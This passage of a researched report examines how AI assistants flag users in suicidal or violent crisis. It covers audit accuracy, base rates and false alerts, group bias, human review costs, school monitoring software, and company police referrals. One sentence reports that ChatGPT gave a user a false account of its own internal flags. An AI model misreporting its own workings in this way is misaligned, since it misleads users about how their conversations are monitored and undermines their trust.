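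Ash gave crisis resources in all six cases. Stamatis and colleagues use this result to put an upper limit on the rate of complete failures, in which a user at risk receives no resources. When a sample contains no failures, statisticians estimate the highest plausible rate by dividing three by the sample size, which here gives 0.5% of all conversations. Only 1% of the sampled conversations contained any suicidal thoughts or self-injury, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that a large share of users at risk received no resources. The true rate is probably much lower, but showing that would take a far larger random sample.

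Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot. The audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and they may differ from those who refused. The company keeps the transcripts private, which protects the users but prevents outsiders from rechecking the labels, so readers have to trust the company's account of its own product.

### Predicting suicidal behavior

The Ash clinicians judged whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, but they did not follow the users to see what happened next. Under their definition, the man from the first section who asks about rehoming his dog and writing to his brother would not count as a case, so software that did not flag him would be scored as correct. The bereaved woman who sometimes would rather not wake up might count as a case, although she is very unlikely to act.

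The best evidence on predicting behavior comes from medical data. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 instances of suicide or self-harm. Most of the software used health records, insurance claims or national registries. Only suicides and self-harm treated in hospital counted as cases. The researchers excluded studies that predicted only suicidal thoughts.

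In studies that followed patients over time, the software gave a high-risk label to about 45% of those who later died by suicide. Of the people it labeled high risk, about 6% died by suicide. It labeled a similar share of those later treated in hospital for self-harm, and 17% of the people it labeled high risk went on to have such treatment. Around 95% of people who did not harm themselves were correctly not labeled high risk, but this is less impressive because nearly everyone belongs to that group.

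Some studies reported much better results because of how they selected people. Case-control studies compare people who have already harmed themselves with people who have not, often in equal numbers. Spittal and colleagues explain that this tends to exaggerate accuracy. The pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in case-control studies but 46% in studies that followed patients over time. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias overall.

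They conclude that the software is too inaccurate to find people at risk or to decide who should receive treatment, and no better than the risk questionnaires that many clinical guidelines already advise against using for those purposes. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated in hospital for self-harm instead of sorting patients into high and low risk.

Risk scores have some predictive value. In one of the studies, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days, nearly ten times what would be expected by chance. A service that could offer cheap, harmless help to everyone in that top 5% might find the score useful. It would be a poor basis for sending police to someone's home, because almost none of the people with high scores would have died, and about half of the deaths would occur among people with lower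 scores.

The studies in the meta-analysis mostly don't show whether conversations with assistants are more informative than health records, because they didn't use such conversations. A conversation can contain a statement of intent from an hour ago, while a health record may contain nothing more recent than last month's appointment. But an assistant usually doesn't know about a previous hospital stay unless the user mentions it. To find out which is more informative, researchers would need to link many conversations to later deaths and hospital visits, which would itself seriously intrude on the lives of the people in the study.

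### Errors in the yardsticks

All these figures assume that the answers used to check the estimates are correct. Questionnaires are the least intrusive check, because users report their own symptoms, but people fill them in carelessly or choose not to be frank. Tieleman and colleagues had Claude compare 750 Ash users' questionnaires with their conversations. It found passages that contradicted the overall score for 10% of users, and for 33% of those who reported minimal symptoms. Someone might answer "not at all" to the question about sleep problems and then tell Ash that they had been awake all night. About 7% of users gave the same answer to every question.

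Some of the system's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in people's questionnaire answers. But the comparison depends on another language model's interpretation of what people wrote, so it can't show which was right. A person may also have had a reason for answering "not at all". When software treats the conversation as more accurate than the questionnaire, it disregards what that person chose to disclose.

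Clinicians can make up for some of this by considering context, and they often agree when the question is narrow. The Ash reviewers agreed with each other on 97% of conversations. But they could judge only the written conversation and couldn't ask follow-up questions, as a psychologist meeting a patient can.

Agreement is lower when the question calls for more judgment. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six clinicians use a detailed scoring guide to rate how safely chatbots responded to people who might be suicidal. The clinicians disagreed about 25% of the time, and the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst. The 71% to 77% agreement that OpenAI reported among its own clinicians, mentioned earlier, is similar. Two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree about half the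 time.

Both figures concern the quality of the chatbot's reply. Agreement about a user's state could be higher, since clinicians may find it easier to recognize suicidal thoughts than to agree on the best response to them. Or it could be lower, for something like an early manic episode.

Simulated users may not fully avoid the problem, even though researchers decide in advance how much danger each one is in. Bentley and colleagues wrote ten profiles that varied in suicide risk and in openness about it. Language models played these people in 90 conversations with chatbots, and clinicians who had not written the profiles then rated each person's apparent risk. Their ratings matched the intended risk level 72% of the time. When they differed, the clinicians nearly always saw less risk than the profile specified.

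The simulated users may not have expressed the danger they were supposed to be in, or the clinicians may have overlooked it. If the profile counts as the truth, a chatbot could be marked wrong for missing something that experienced clinicians couldn't see either.

The match was even worse for openness, at 37%. This is a serious weakness because people who hint at their distress are the most important to detect, and the simulations didn't reliably produce them. The clinicians rated the simulated users' communication as only somewhat realistic and said the users tended to repeat themselves.

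OpenAI chooses test conversations that its models are likely to fail on, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Users therefore can't work out from those rates how likely a flag on their account is to be wrong.

Chatbots could avoid some of these errors by asking the user directly, but Bentley and colleagues found that they often didn't. When GPT-4o rated the 90 conversations using the clinicians' scoring guide, it gave half of them the worst rating for confirming risk, because the chatbot hadn't checked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or currently unsafe. The chatbots tested were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models may do better. The clinicians and the main researchers worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed the scoring guide.

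### Race, dialect and language

An average can hide large differences between groups. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues collected Facebook posts and PHQ-9 depression scores from 868 Americans, half Black and half white, with similar ages and the same balance of men and women. White participants with more severe depression used words like "I" and "me" more often, but there was no such relationship among Black participants. Several groups of words that express self-criticism, worthlessness or a sense of not belonging showed the same pattern.

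The researchers then trained one model on posts by white participants and another on a similar amount of text by Black participants. They tested each model on people from both groups whose posts it had not been trained on. The table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with the PHQ-9 scores.

| Model trained on posts by | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
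| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training a model on Black participants' posts did not reduce the bias. That model even did better on white participants than on Black participants. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black Americans' language, or that it may show in ways the study didn't measure, such as tone of voice.

Two published replies dispute how widely this result applies. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, argues that the researchers used a weak modeling method and left out details needed to explain the odd result in the second row. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, points out that Facebook is a public place where people who face prejudice have good reason not to display mental illness, and that they may say much more to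 a therapist or a chatbot. He adds that newer language models were trained on far more text, probably including more by Black writers.

De Freitas's argument is plausible, so private conversations with assistants are the natural place to test the finding. The existing data are too limited for that, because only 12 of the 195 higher scorers in the ChatGPT study were Black, far too few for a reliable separate estimate. Tieleman and colleagues say that anyone who wants to use their system on a wider population should first report how well it works for different groups. If the gap persists in private conversations, Black users would give up as much privacy as everyone else but be less likely to be noticed when they need help.

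Race is also an imprecise proxy for how a person writes. Rai and colleagues grouped people by self-reported race, not dialect, so their results can't show whether features of African American English or something else made the models less accurate. De Freitas notes that Black Americans differ widely among themselves in education, income and cultural identity. A single accuracy figure for all Black users could be as misleading as one for all users.

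A signal of a person's mental state in one language can be missing in another because the grammar differs. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* describes a model for posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media service, in which first-person singular pronouns did not play an important part. One likely reason is that Chinese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so depressed people can write about themselves without typing "I". Chinese writers also use the pronoun for other purposes, such as creating a sense of closeness with the reader.

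The signal can still appear in Chinese. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, asked students to recall good and bad memories. Those with depressive symptoms used more first-person singular pronouns when describing the bad memories. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* similarly reports that young adults' depressive symptoms were related to the language of their negative stories but not of their positive ones. The topic may therefore matter as much as the language a person writes in, which is another reason to expect weak signals in conversations about recipes and code.

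Large language models don't depend on pronoun counts and can work in many languages, so they may avoid some of these problems. This still has to be tested, and Li and colleagues list insufficient validation across cultures among the main unresolved issues with using such models to measure psychological states. A company that has tested its software mainly in English can't assume that the same threshold will produce the same mix of missed cases and false alarms in other languages or cultures.

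### Psychosis, mania and emotional dependence

Accuracy is least clear for the other conditions that OpenAI looks for. In October 2025, OpenAI published how often its system found signs of psychosis, mania and emotional dependence, and how often ChatGPT's replies met its standards, but not how often the system was right about the user. The Ash audit can't provide that figure, because Stamatis and colleagues say they have not validated their method for delusions or mania, and that each would need its own instructions for the judge and its own checks by clinicians.

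Some evidence suggests that writing can reveal how severe a person's psychosis is. Arcan and Niland cite a study in which software used weekly diaries by patients in a first episode of psychosis to predict their scores on standard clinical scales. On a scale of psychotic symptoms, its errors were about as large as the differences between clinicians rating the same patient. But these patients already had a diagnosis and were writing regular diaries, so estimating how ill they were is a different task from finding the few users with psychosis among hundreds of millions who have never seen a psychiatrist.

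Checking such estimates is also harder than checking estimates of depression. A questionnaire is less useful when a condition makes people less aware that anything is wrong. The sleepless driver who feels invincible would probably report feeling wonderful. Clinicians who read only the transcript may not know whether an employer really is spying on the user. To recognize mania, they would also want to know how the user normally behaves, which a single conversation may not show.

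Much of the evidence for emotional dependence lies outside the chat. A widower who talks to ChatGPT every evening might be neglecting his friends, or he might have outlived them. To find out how often its flags are correct, OpenAI would have to ask the people it flagged, and perhaps their families, about their lives.

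## Why most alerts about a rare crisis can be false

Just over half of the Ash judge's flags were right in a random sample where about 1% of conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If such conversations were rarer, the same judge would raise about as many false alarms but find fewer true cases, so a smaller share of its flags would be right.

### From specificity to false alerts

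Positive predictive value depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator of this fraction is the share of all users who are in crisis and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all users who are flagged by mistake.

OpenAI's weekly figure for users who show explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent is 0.15%, or 1,500 people in a million. If a system found all of them and had the 99.16% specificity that Stamatis and colleagues measured for the Ash judge, it would also wrongly flag 0.84% of the other 998,500 users, or about 8,400 people. About 15% of its roughly 9,900 alerts would be correct.

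The Ash figure has a 95% confidence interval from 98.1% to 99.7%. The table repeats the calculation at both ends of that interval, and at the specificity needed for half the alerts to be right.

| Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.1% | 1,500 | 19,000 | 7% |
| 99.16% | 1,500 | 8,400 | 15% |
| 99.7% | 1,500 | 3,000 | 33% |
| 99.85% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50% |

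Raising specificity by less than a percentage point, from 99.16% to 99.85%, removes more than four fifths of the false alerts, but the higher figure is hard to verify. A company would need about 2,000 non-crisis conversations without a single false alarm to be confident of 99.85%, based on the method the Ash researchers used for missed cases, which divides three by the sample size.

OpenAI compares detecting a rare crisis to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test that correctly clears 99.9% of healthy people would still flag about ten healthy people for each sick one.

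Software that predicts suicidal behavior is affected even more, because it is less accurate. Spittal and colleagues calculated how often its high-risk labels would be right in different populations, given its typical accuracy. Among people who have just left hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 2% die by suicide within a year, and 11% to 17% of high-risk labels would be right. In the general population, where the yearly rate is about 0.01%, at most 0.1% would be right.

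Standards from clinical research can therefore be far too lax for a mass-market assistant. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) mentions a review that judged 35 suicide prediction studies against targets of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. Every study either missed these targets or had a high risk of bias. Among the million users above, a system that only just met the targets would produce 1,200 true alerts and about 499,000 false ones.

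### How much depends on the assumptions

The 15% figure combines the Ash judge's results on single conversations with OpenAI's base rate, which counts users over a week. Someone who has ten conversations in a week could be wrongly flagged in any of them. If those errors were independent, about 8% of users who were not in crisis would get at least one false flag, and only about 2% of flagged users would be true cases.

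The base rate is also uncertain because OpenAI estimated it with a detection system that makes errors. If half of the 0.15% were flagged by mistake, the share of correct alerts in the main example would fall from 15% to 8%. The share would also fall if the system in the example missed some true cases, because the number of false alarms would stay the same.

The example may be too pessimistic. People use Ash to talk about their mental health, so even its non-crisis conversations are full of sadness and fear. Most requests to ChatGPT are easier to rule out as crises. Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are emotional. If the same were true of ChatGPT, and the Ash judge's error rate applied only to those conversations, there would be about 240 false alerts per million users, and 86% of alerts would be right. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because fiction, homework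 and medical questions can also cause false alarms.

So the true figure for a given assistant could be very low or quite high, and outsiders can't work it out without the company's own measurements. A good result on a test set is a poor substitute for those measurements. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares a crisis filter made by Verily, a health technology company, with moderation models from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The comparison used 1,800 simulated messages written for the study and 794 mental health messages from an existing NVIDIA dataset. The paper then projects how many alerts would be right if 0.5% of messages involved a crisis.

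| System | Test messages | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts right at a 0.5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 38% |
| Verily | NVIDIA | 98.2% | 85.9% | 3% |
| OpenAI | Verily | 41.9% | 99.9% | 68% |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA | 88.2% | 89.9% | 4% |
| NVIDIA | Verily | 75.9% | 75.6% | 2% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA | 90.7% | 88.6% | 4% |

OpenAI's model had the best specificity on Verily's messages, with one false alarm in 900, but it missed 523 of the 900 crises. Some of these, such as neglect, were outside the categories it was designed to detect. The estimate that 68% of its alerts would be right depends heavily on that single false alarm, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 95%.

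On the NVIDIA messages, no system's alerts would be right more than about 4% of the time. One likely reason is that this set included harmless messages that resembled dangerous ones, whereas Verily's non-crisis messages were about routine matters such as appointments and insurance. Ordinary use of an assistant includes both kinds of harmless message, but neither dataset reproduces their real proportions.

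Eight of the nine researchers work for Verily and own shares in it. Even so, they conclude that the best systems will produce too many false alarms to operate without people checking the alerts.

### What human review adds and costs

Human review would make the alerts in the main example much more accurate if the reviewer confirmed 90% of the true alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Share in crisis |
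|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 1,500 | 8,400 | 15% |
| Passed on by the reviewer | 1,350 | 420 | 76% |
| Cleared by the reviewer | 150 | 7,980 | 2% |

About three quarters of the remaining alerts would be correct. But the reviewers would have wrongly dismissed 150 people who were in crisis, and to clear false alerts they would have read about 8,400 conversations of people who were not in crisis. Review therefore replaces some of the harm from inaccurate software with a loss of privacy. This loss is less visible than a mistaken call to a relative, because people may never learn that a stranger read their conversation and dismissed the alert.

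*aipsy-judge* (2026), which presents a model for checking how chatbots handle crises, does not account for this loss of privacy. It compares the crisis flag to a smoke alarm and argues that "a false positive costs a human a second look". That is true of the test conversations the model was built to assess. In a deployed assistant, a false positive also means that a reviewer reads something a real person wrote believing they were alone.

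The base rate is a weekly figure, so false alerts would recur each week. If they fell at random, more than a third of users who were never in crisis would have a conversation read within a year. In practice, some people, such as novelists, nurses and the recently bereaved, would probably be flagged repeatedly. Fewer people would then be affected, but each would lose more privacy.

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its base rate, so this example would produce 7.9 million alerts a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 16,500 full-time workers. A company that can't hire that many has to raise the alert threshold, as the Ash researchers did when their clinicians couldn't keep up.

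A second language model could check alerts before any person sees them, but this would help only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. In the *aipsy-judge* tests, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged the same 3,000 items and disagreed about the presence of a crisis on only 6.8% of them. This agreement is encouraging if the models are right, but it also suggests that one model might repeat another's errors. The models differed more in how readily they raised a flag, with Claude flagging 16.2% of the items, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. A company's choice of model could therefore raise the number of people flagged by about half.

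### False alarms in school monitoring

AI companies don't publish how often their crisis flags are wrong. The nearest public evidence comes from software that monitors what American schoolchildren write on school accounts and devices. This evidence concerns minors, whom schools have a duty to supervise, and the software also looks for violence, bullying and nudity. The evidence still shows what happens when people have to act on automated flags.

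Over ten months, the monitoring company Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents, according to records Lurye (2025) obtained for *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 from homework. One student said she was flagged because a friend's college essay she was editing contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

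These alerts had probably passed human review already. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'*, explain that Gaggle's software sends a screenshot to the company's own staff, who alert the school only if they think the problem might be serious. The main example, in which 76% of alerts are right after review, may therefore be too optimistic. If the reviewers in that example dismissed about two thirds of the false alarms instead of 95%, only a third of the alerts would be right. The comparison is loose, because Gaggle looks for more kinds of trouble and nobody knows their base rates.

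In Vancouver, Washington, Bryan and Lurye found that Gaggle had raised alerts about nearly 2,200 students, roughly one in ten, within a year. At one arts school it was about one in four, which fits the expectation that people who write about dark subjects trigger more false alarms. One student there had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. The alerts also created new copies of private writing. When reporters asked for records, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents.

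School officials in Lawrence defend the software, saying it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a counselor in Vancouver said an alert lets her meet a student she might not otherwise have met. Neither claim includes a rate of missed cases, and Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably lowers student suicide rates.

In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found that only six reported having a human review team. Two said their staff respond to crises themselves, which can include contacting the police.

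Nine current and former Lawrence students have sued the district over the monitoring. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that the district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar service and that a jury trial is scheduled for January 2027.

### Matching the threshold to the response

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is in crisis, B the good that a response does if they are, and C the harm it does if they are not. The response is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

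p > C ÷ (B + C)

The ratios in the next table are invented, and people will disagree about them, but they show how much the answer can vary.

| Response | Assumed ratio of B to C | Lowest probability that justifies it | False alarms tolerated per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number in the chat | 200 to 1 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Message to a contact the user chose | 10 to 1 | 9% | 10 |
| Police visit | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 |

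On these figures, an alert with a 15% chance of being right would justify showing a helpline number or messaging a chosen contact, but not sending the police. The harm of a false alarm should include the loss of privacy and any stigma from a wrong label. The benefit of a correct alert can also be reduced, because a forced intervention may hurt someone who really is in crisis. If the intervention does more harm than good even for people in crisis, it isn't justified however likely the alert is to be right.

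The rule applies to each alert's own chance of being right, not the average across all alerts. Of 10,000 alerts, 1,000 might each have a 50% chance of being right and the rest an 11% chance, for an average of about 15%. A company could show a helpline number to everyone in this group but send a reviewer only the 1,000 conversations with a 50% chance. Strangers would then read a tenth as many conversations as if the company sent them all.

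*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites a US primary care study that assumed a specificity of 95%. In that study, offering flagged patients a safety plan and telephone calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of them would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, the threshold was 1.7%. A tool that is wrong about nearly everyone it flags can therefore still be worth using if the response is cheap and helpful. These figures are for patients already in a doctor's care, so applying them to an assistant would also require accounting for the loss of privacy from scanning conversations.

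A police visit usually depends on a harder prediction, that someone will act within hours. The main example counts users as true cases if they show explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent, and most such users will not die that day. *Suicide risk assessment* models how the time frame affects predictions about patients who have recently left psychiatric care. It estimates about 77 false positives for each correct prediction of suicide over a year, and at least 4,600 over a single day. Some of those false positives are people who die later. A clear statement of intent in a chat could also raise the probability well above that of a typical patient, but an alert that is accurate about what a person wrote may still poorly predict whether they will act within hours.

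Some companies choose to risk false alarms rather than miss a real crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes alerts sent to teenagers' parents after trained staff have reviewed the conversation. OpenAI accepts that it may sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and thinks this is better than staying silent. MMGuardian, an app that lets parents monitor a child's phone, also sends suicide alerts. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, report that these are deliberately very sensitive, so slang or messages about another person trigger some of them. Nobody outside the company has validated the alerts.

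A system may raise few alerts even if its developer says it prefers false alarms to missed crises. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes a test by the children's online safety nonprofit Common Sense Media. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT's system sent parents only two notifications. OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched and that linking a parent's account can take several hours. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without producing an alert. A prompt that warrants a helpline number doesn't always warrant a message to a parent, so the right number of notifications was probably below 251, but the test results aren't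 enough to determine how far below.

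## Who acts on an alert

An alert about a teenager can fail at three points. The software may not flag the conversation, a reviewer may decide that it isn't serious enough, or the message may reach the parent late. In the Common Sense Media test described above, which Chakarian covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, parents received only two notifications. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group found failures in five key areas.

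The number of notifications doesn't show at which stage the other alerts were lost. If the software missed the signs, OpenAI would need a lower threshold. If reviewers had a backlog, OpenAI would need more staff, and a lower threshold would lengthen the delay.

Alerts about adults can follow a similar process, but there is no parent to notify. The company has to decide whether to tell anyone else about the user's state and, if so, whom.

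### The range of responses

The table lists the main responses in rough order of intrusiveness, based mostly on OpenAI's published policies.

| Response | Who learns about the user's state | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tone or more cautious answers | Nobody | Usually not |
| Crisis line on the screen | Nobody, unless the user calls | Yes |
| Refused request or different model | Nobody | A refusal is obvious, but a switch of model may not be |
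| Conversation ended or account paused | Possibly nobody | Yes |
| Human review | Company reviewers | OpenAI describes no notice |
| Notice to a chosen contact | Reviewers and the contact | Yes |
| Account ban | Reviewers | Yes |
| Report to the police | Reviewers, police and perhaps a court | OpenAI describes no notice |

The mildest responses to an alert are the easiest for users to miss. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be more cautious about giving out information that could be misused if a user's recent chats contained warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Someone who drafted a thriller with ChatGPT on Monday might ask on Thursday how a burglar alarm works, get a vague answer, and never learn that the earlier chat was the reason.

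Users decide whether to call a crisis line, but calling can bring the police. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, explain that hotline staff sometimes call law enforcement when they judge the danger to be imminent. Some people who have been through a suicidal crisis avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital, yet an assistant may keep giving them the number.

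Ending the conversation is a stronger step. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT do this automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that it may pause the account if this happens several times. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that ending a conversation can amount to abandoning someone in a crisis, which may itself be harmful.

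The warning is about suicide, but it also applies to some people who talk about violence. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder might repeatedly describe unwanted thoughts of hurting his family that horrify him and that he has no wish to act on. Software that looks for a fixation on violence could easily misclassify him as a threat.

Human review is the first step at which another person learns anything about the user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff assess flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. A reviewer may therefore read far more than the message that triggered the flag. The reviewer can dismiss the case, send it for closer investigation or find that the user broke the rules.

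OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and requires them to keep it confidential. It does not mention notifying users whose conversations a reviewer reads and dismisses. Users can't rely on ChatGPT to tell them, since it gave one user, Allan Brooks, a false account of its own internal flags.

OpenAI can notify a chosen contact only if the user is an adult who has turned on Trusted Contact. A ban directly affects only the user. OpenAI may also disable the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, though users can appeal. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

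### Danger to others and danger to oneself

Inferring that a user intends to hurt someone else differs from inferring that the user is in distress. Reviewers who suspect a planned attack can look for a target, a weapon and a date, but distress may not involve a plan, and most people in distress don't threaten anyone.

Once a person has reviewed the case, OpenAI treats a risk of harm to others differently from a risk of self-harm. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. For users who may harm themselves, ChatGPT shows local crisis resources, encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust and, in the most serious cases, directs them to emergency help. OpenAI may also alert a teenager's parents or a contact chosen by an adult user.

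Detection of self-harm and of harm to others is less separate. The safety summaries described earlier cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others in one system, and OpenAI uses mental health experts to help assess difficult cases of possible violence. This makes sense because the same person can be at risk of both. The 56-year-old man with paranoid beliefs killed both his mother and himself, and a reviewer trying to forecast what he might do would have had to judge how firmly he held those beliefs.

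An estimate of someone's mental state can therefore contribute to a police report, even though OpenAI does not report users for distress alone. This matters most for users with psychosis, whose fears about other people may sound like threats to harm those people. It could also affect the novelist if a character plans a murder instead of a suicide.

### What changed in OpenAI's policy

In August 2025, OpenAI was already reporting some users to the police. Its reviewers could refer a case if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy.

 

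Two months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged a Canadian user. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, the user killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After the killer's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

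On February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian minister responsible for AI. She said that in June 2025 the company had not identified the credible and imminent planning that its threshold required. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that the company would report the same account under the new criteria.

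By O'Leary's account, this change came before the shooting. She dates the work on the criteria to several months before her letter, which she wrote in the same month as the attack. She doesn't explain what prompted it. The shooting did lead to further commitments, including a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the community in April.

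The more flexible criteria make reviewers rely more on inference. If a user names a target and a date, reviewers can act mostly on what the user has disclosed, but if the user names neither, they have to infer the intention from other signs. The new criteria might have led police to the Tumbler Ridge killer in time, but they will also send police to some people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many.

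OpenAI still does not appear to treat self-harm as a reason to report an adult to the police. The April 2026 policy mentions police referrals only for harm to others. Minors are a partial exception. In September 2025, *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* (Pring, 2025) covered changes aimed largely at teenagers. Altman wrote at the time that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts and OpenAI could not reach the parents, it would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

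This means no police officer would come to the door of the man who is rehoming his dog, even if the software correctly connected his conversations. If he had not chosen a contact, the response would involve only him and the company. A later section discusses whether that is the right outcome.

Including self-harm would also lead to far more police reports. If OpenAI reported one in a thousand of the roughly 1.35 million people who show explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent each week, it would make about 17,500 police reports a quarter.

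### Two hundred referrals

The actual number is far smaller. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the flexible criteria increased the number. It also didn't say which countries were involved, how many referrals concerned a specific person, or how many led to an arrest.

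OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave the information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

The farmer was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. That puts his arrest around June 20, so his case probably isn't among the 200 referrals made from July onward. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not see whether ChatGPT had encouraged him, misunderstood him or treated the exchange as fiction.

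The other news report was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Neither example can show how often referrals prevent violence. Estimating that would require knowing what happened after every referral, including those where the police found nothing, and what users did after OpenAI decided not to report them.

OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report may provide some of this. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. OpenAI has promised to explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other safety issues, and to include anonymized examples, policy changes and relevant data. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. A full count of referrals would be of little use for judging accuracy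 unless OpenAI also reported how many were mistaken.

### Anthropic's report to the police

Anthropic has also reported a user. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a local news account of a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company decided the threat was credible and told the police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony.

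According to the sheriff, the woman admitted that she used Claude like a diary. She seems not to have known that Anthropic's employees could read what she wrote. This makes it harder to tell from her words whether she was dangerous. A threat sent to its target is partly an attempt to frighten someone, whereas the same words in a diary may be a way of getting rid of anger. But people can also put real plans in diaries, so her using Claude this way doesn't rule out that she was dangerous.

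The published account doesn't explain how Anthropic decided that this threat was credible, or whether it considered her state of mind. The process closely resembles OpenAI's, in which software raises the flag and a person decides what to do. It also has the same weakness for the user, who had no chance to explain herself to the reviewer before the company called the police.

### The people who read the conversations

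Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation for the Observer, introduces a woman called Sarah who used to feel as though she read people's diaries for a living. It describes a tiny team that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

A backlog of alerts undermines the case for review in a crisis. If a reviewer opens a conversation two days after someone wrote that they meant to die that night, the user has lost their privacy and gained nothing. A tiny team can avoid a backlog only by setting a high threshold for alerts, which means it will miss more cases.

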